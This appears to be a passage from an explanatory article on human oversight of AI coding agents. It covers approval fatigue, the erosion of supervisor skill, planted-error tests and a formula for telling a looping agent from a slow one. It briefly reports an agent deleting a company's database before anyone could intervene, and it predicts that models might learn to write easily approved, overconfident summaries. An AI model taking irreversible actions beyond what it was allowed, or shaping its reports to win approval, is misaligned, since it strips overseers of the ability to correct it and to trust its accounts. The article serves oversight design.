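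Attention also fades with repetition. Users approve 93% of permission requests, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because an attentive user would approve the same share if 93% of requests were harmless. But someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests in a row may approve the next one without reading it. The programmer Simon Willison thinks asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't produce safe behavior, and he prefers letting software screen the actions.

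Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents not only bores people but gradually weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As they summarize it, the more an automated system can do, the less its operators practice the task and the less they know about the system's current state. This leaves them poorly prepared to take over when the system fails, especially in the rare, difficult cases that most need a person.

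For coding agents, the argument is that developers who write less code become worse at judging it. They also understand a project less well when they review an agent's changes than when they make the changes themselves, so they take longer to find even simple faults. They then rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed the tests. If companies train models on users' approvals, the models may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would weaken supervision further.

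This is a position paper, and its evidence is stronger for some steps of its argument than for others. Lapses in attention are a long-standing problem among operators of automated systems. The evidence that AI use erodes skill comes partly from other activities, such as writing essays with a language model, and some of it is self-reported. The feedback loop through training is a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize, often as part of a long plan already under way.

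### Approving every step or being able to intervene

Anthropic draws a more optimistic conclusion from its data. It argues that effective oversight depends on "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and does not require approval of every action. It opposes rules requiring people to approve each step, because such rules would slow the work without necessarily making it safer.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that people's attention should be saved for decisions that need it. They recommend letting agents complete a logical unit of work before a person reviews it, and requiring approval only for consequential steps. The two sides disagree over whether people who have stopped approving each step can still notice trouble. Anthropic's evidence that they can is that experienced users interrupt more often, but this doesn't show what share of the problems they catch. Suppose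 that a new user's agent should be interrupted in 6% of turns and an experienced user's agent, which gets harder tasks, in 18%. If the new user interrupts in 5% of turns and the experienced user in 9%, and every interrupt is justified, the new user catches 83% of the problems and the experienced user only 50%.

A company could measure this directly by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the supervisor finds, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors and also finds seven real ones, there are probably about ten real errors in total, provided that the real ones are no harder to spot. A company could test for loops in the same way, by mixing recordings of stuck agents with recordings of slow but successful ones and measuring how long supervisors take to tell them apart. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of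 workplace surveillance, and that an employer could misuse the results to judge performance.

Other suggestions include breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and having people write down their own view before they see the agent's. These measures take time, and early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

Even an attentive supervisor can be too slow. In April 2026, a coding agent trying an alternative tactic deleted a database belonging to the company PocketOS before anyone could interrupt. People usually want an agent to try something different when the obvious approach fails, and many remedies for loops encourage this. But an alternative can be more dangerous than the repetition it replaces, since a deletion may be impossible to undo, while rerunning a failed test only costs a little money.

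For actions like these, the safeguard has to work before the action runs, either by asking for approval or by denying the agent access. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls in its customers' software were irreversible, so requiring approval for those alone would stop the agent about once in 125 calls. But the software would have to recognize them reliably, because one missed deletion could matter more than all the others it caught.

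### How to tell slow progress from a loop

A supervisor who sees no progress for half an hour has to decide whether the agent is stuck or only slow. The answer depends on how often a working agent would normally show progress, for example by passing another test. Let m be the average time between improvements for an agent that is working normally, and let s be the chance, before the wait begins, that the agent is stuck. If improvements come at random and a stuck agent makes none, then after a time t without improvement the probability that the agent is stuck is

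s / (s + (1 − s)e^(−t/m))

Suppose s is 10%.

| Time without improvement | Probability stuck, if improvements usually come every 10 minutes | Probability stuck, if they usually come every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 23% | 12% |
| 30 minutes | 69% | 15% |
| 1 hour | 98% | 23% |
| 3 hours | Almost 100% | 69% |

The same half hour is therefore good evidence of a problem on one task and almost none on another. Elapsed time is easy to display, but it means little unless the supervisor knows the usual pace. Past runs on similar tasks, or the earlier part of the same run, can give a rough estimate of that pace. Both may be misleading near the end, when the tests that still fail are usually the hardest and even an agent that is working properly slows down.

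A supervisor also needs to know what counts as an improvement. Tool calls, edits and lines of text all accumulate in a loop as fast as they do in useful work. For a coding agent, a more informative display would show:

- the best test result so far and when it last improved;
- whether any relevant file or setting changed between two runs of the same command;
- when the agent last received an error or other result that it had not seen before;
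- which approaches have already failed, in a record that survives compaction;
- what the agent is waiting for, if it is waiting;
- the next action that nobody could undo.

In the date-parser example, the test command ran three times. The display would show an edit before each repeat and one more passing test at step 4, so it would be clear that the agent was making progress. A looping agent would show the same command and the same errors, with no edit in between. An agent waiting for a server to restart would also show no change, which is why the reason for waiting belongs on the list. An agent that had drifted into debugging its own scripts would keep producing new edits and new errors, but its best test result would stay the same.

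Mittal and colleagues propose something similar for agents in general. They suggest organizing an agent's actions by goal and subgoal instead of by time, and marking the points where a person might want to intervene. They haven't tested whether this helps people catch more failures.

A progress display is harder to design when no test can check the agent's work. For a research report, the number of sources read or pages written can keep rising while the argument gets no better. A supervisor can set intermediate goals in advance, such as answering one specific question, and look more closely if the agent misses one. Someone who understands the subject still has to judge whether the answer is good.
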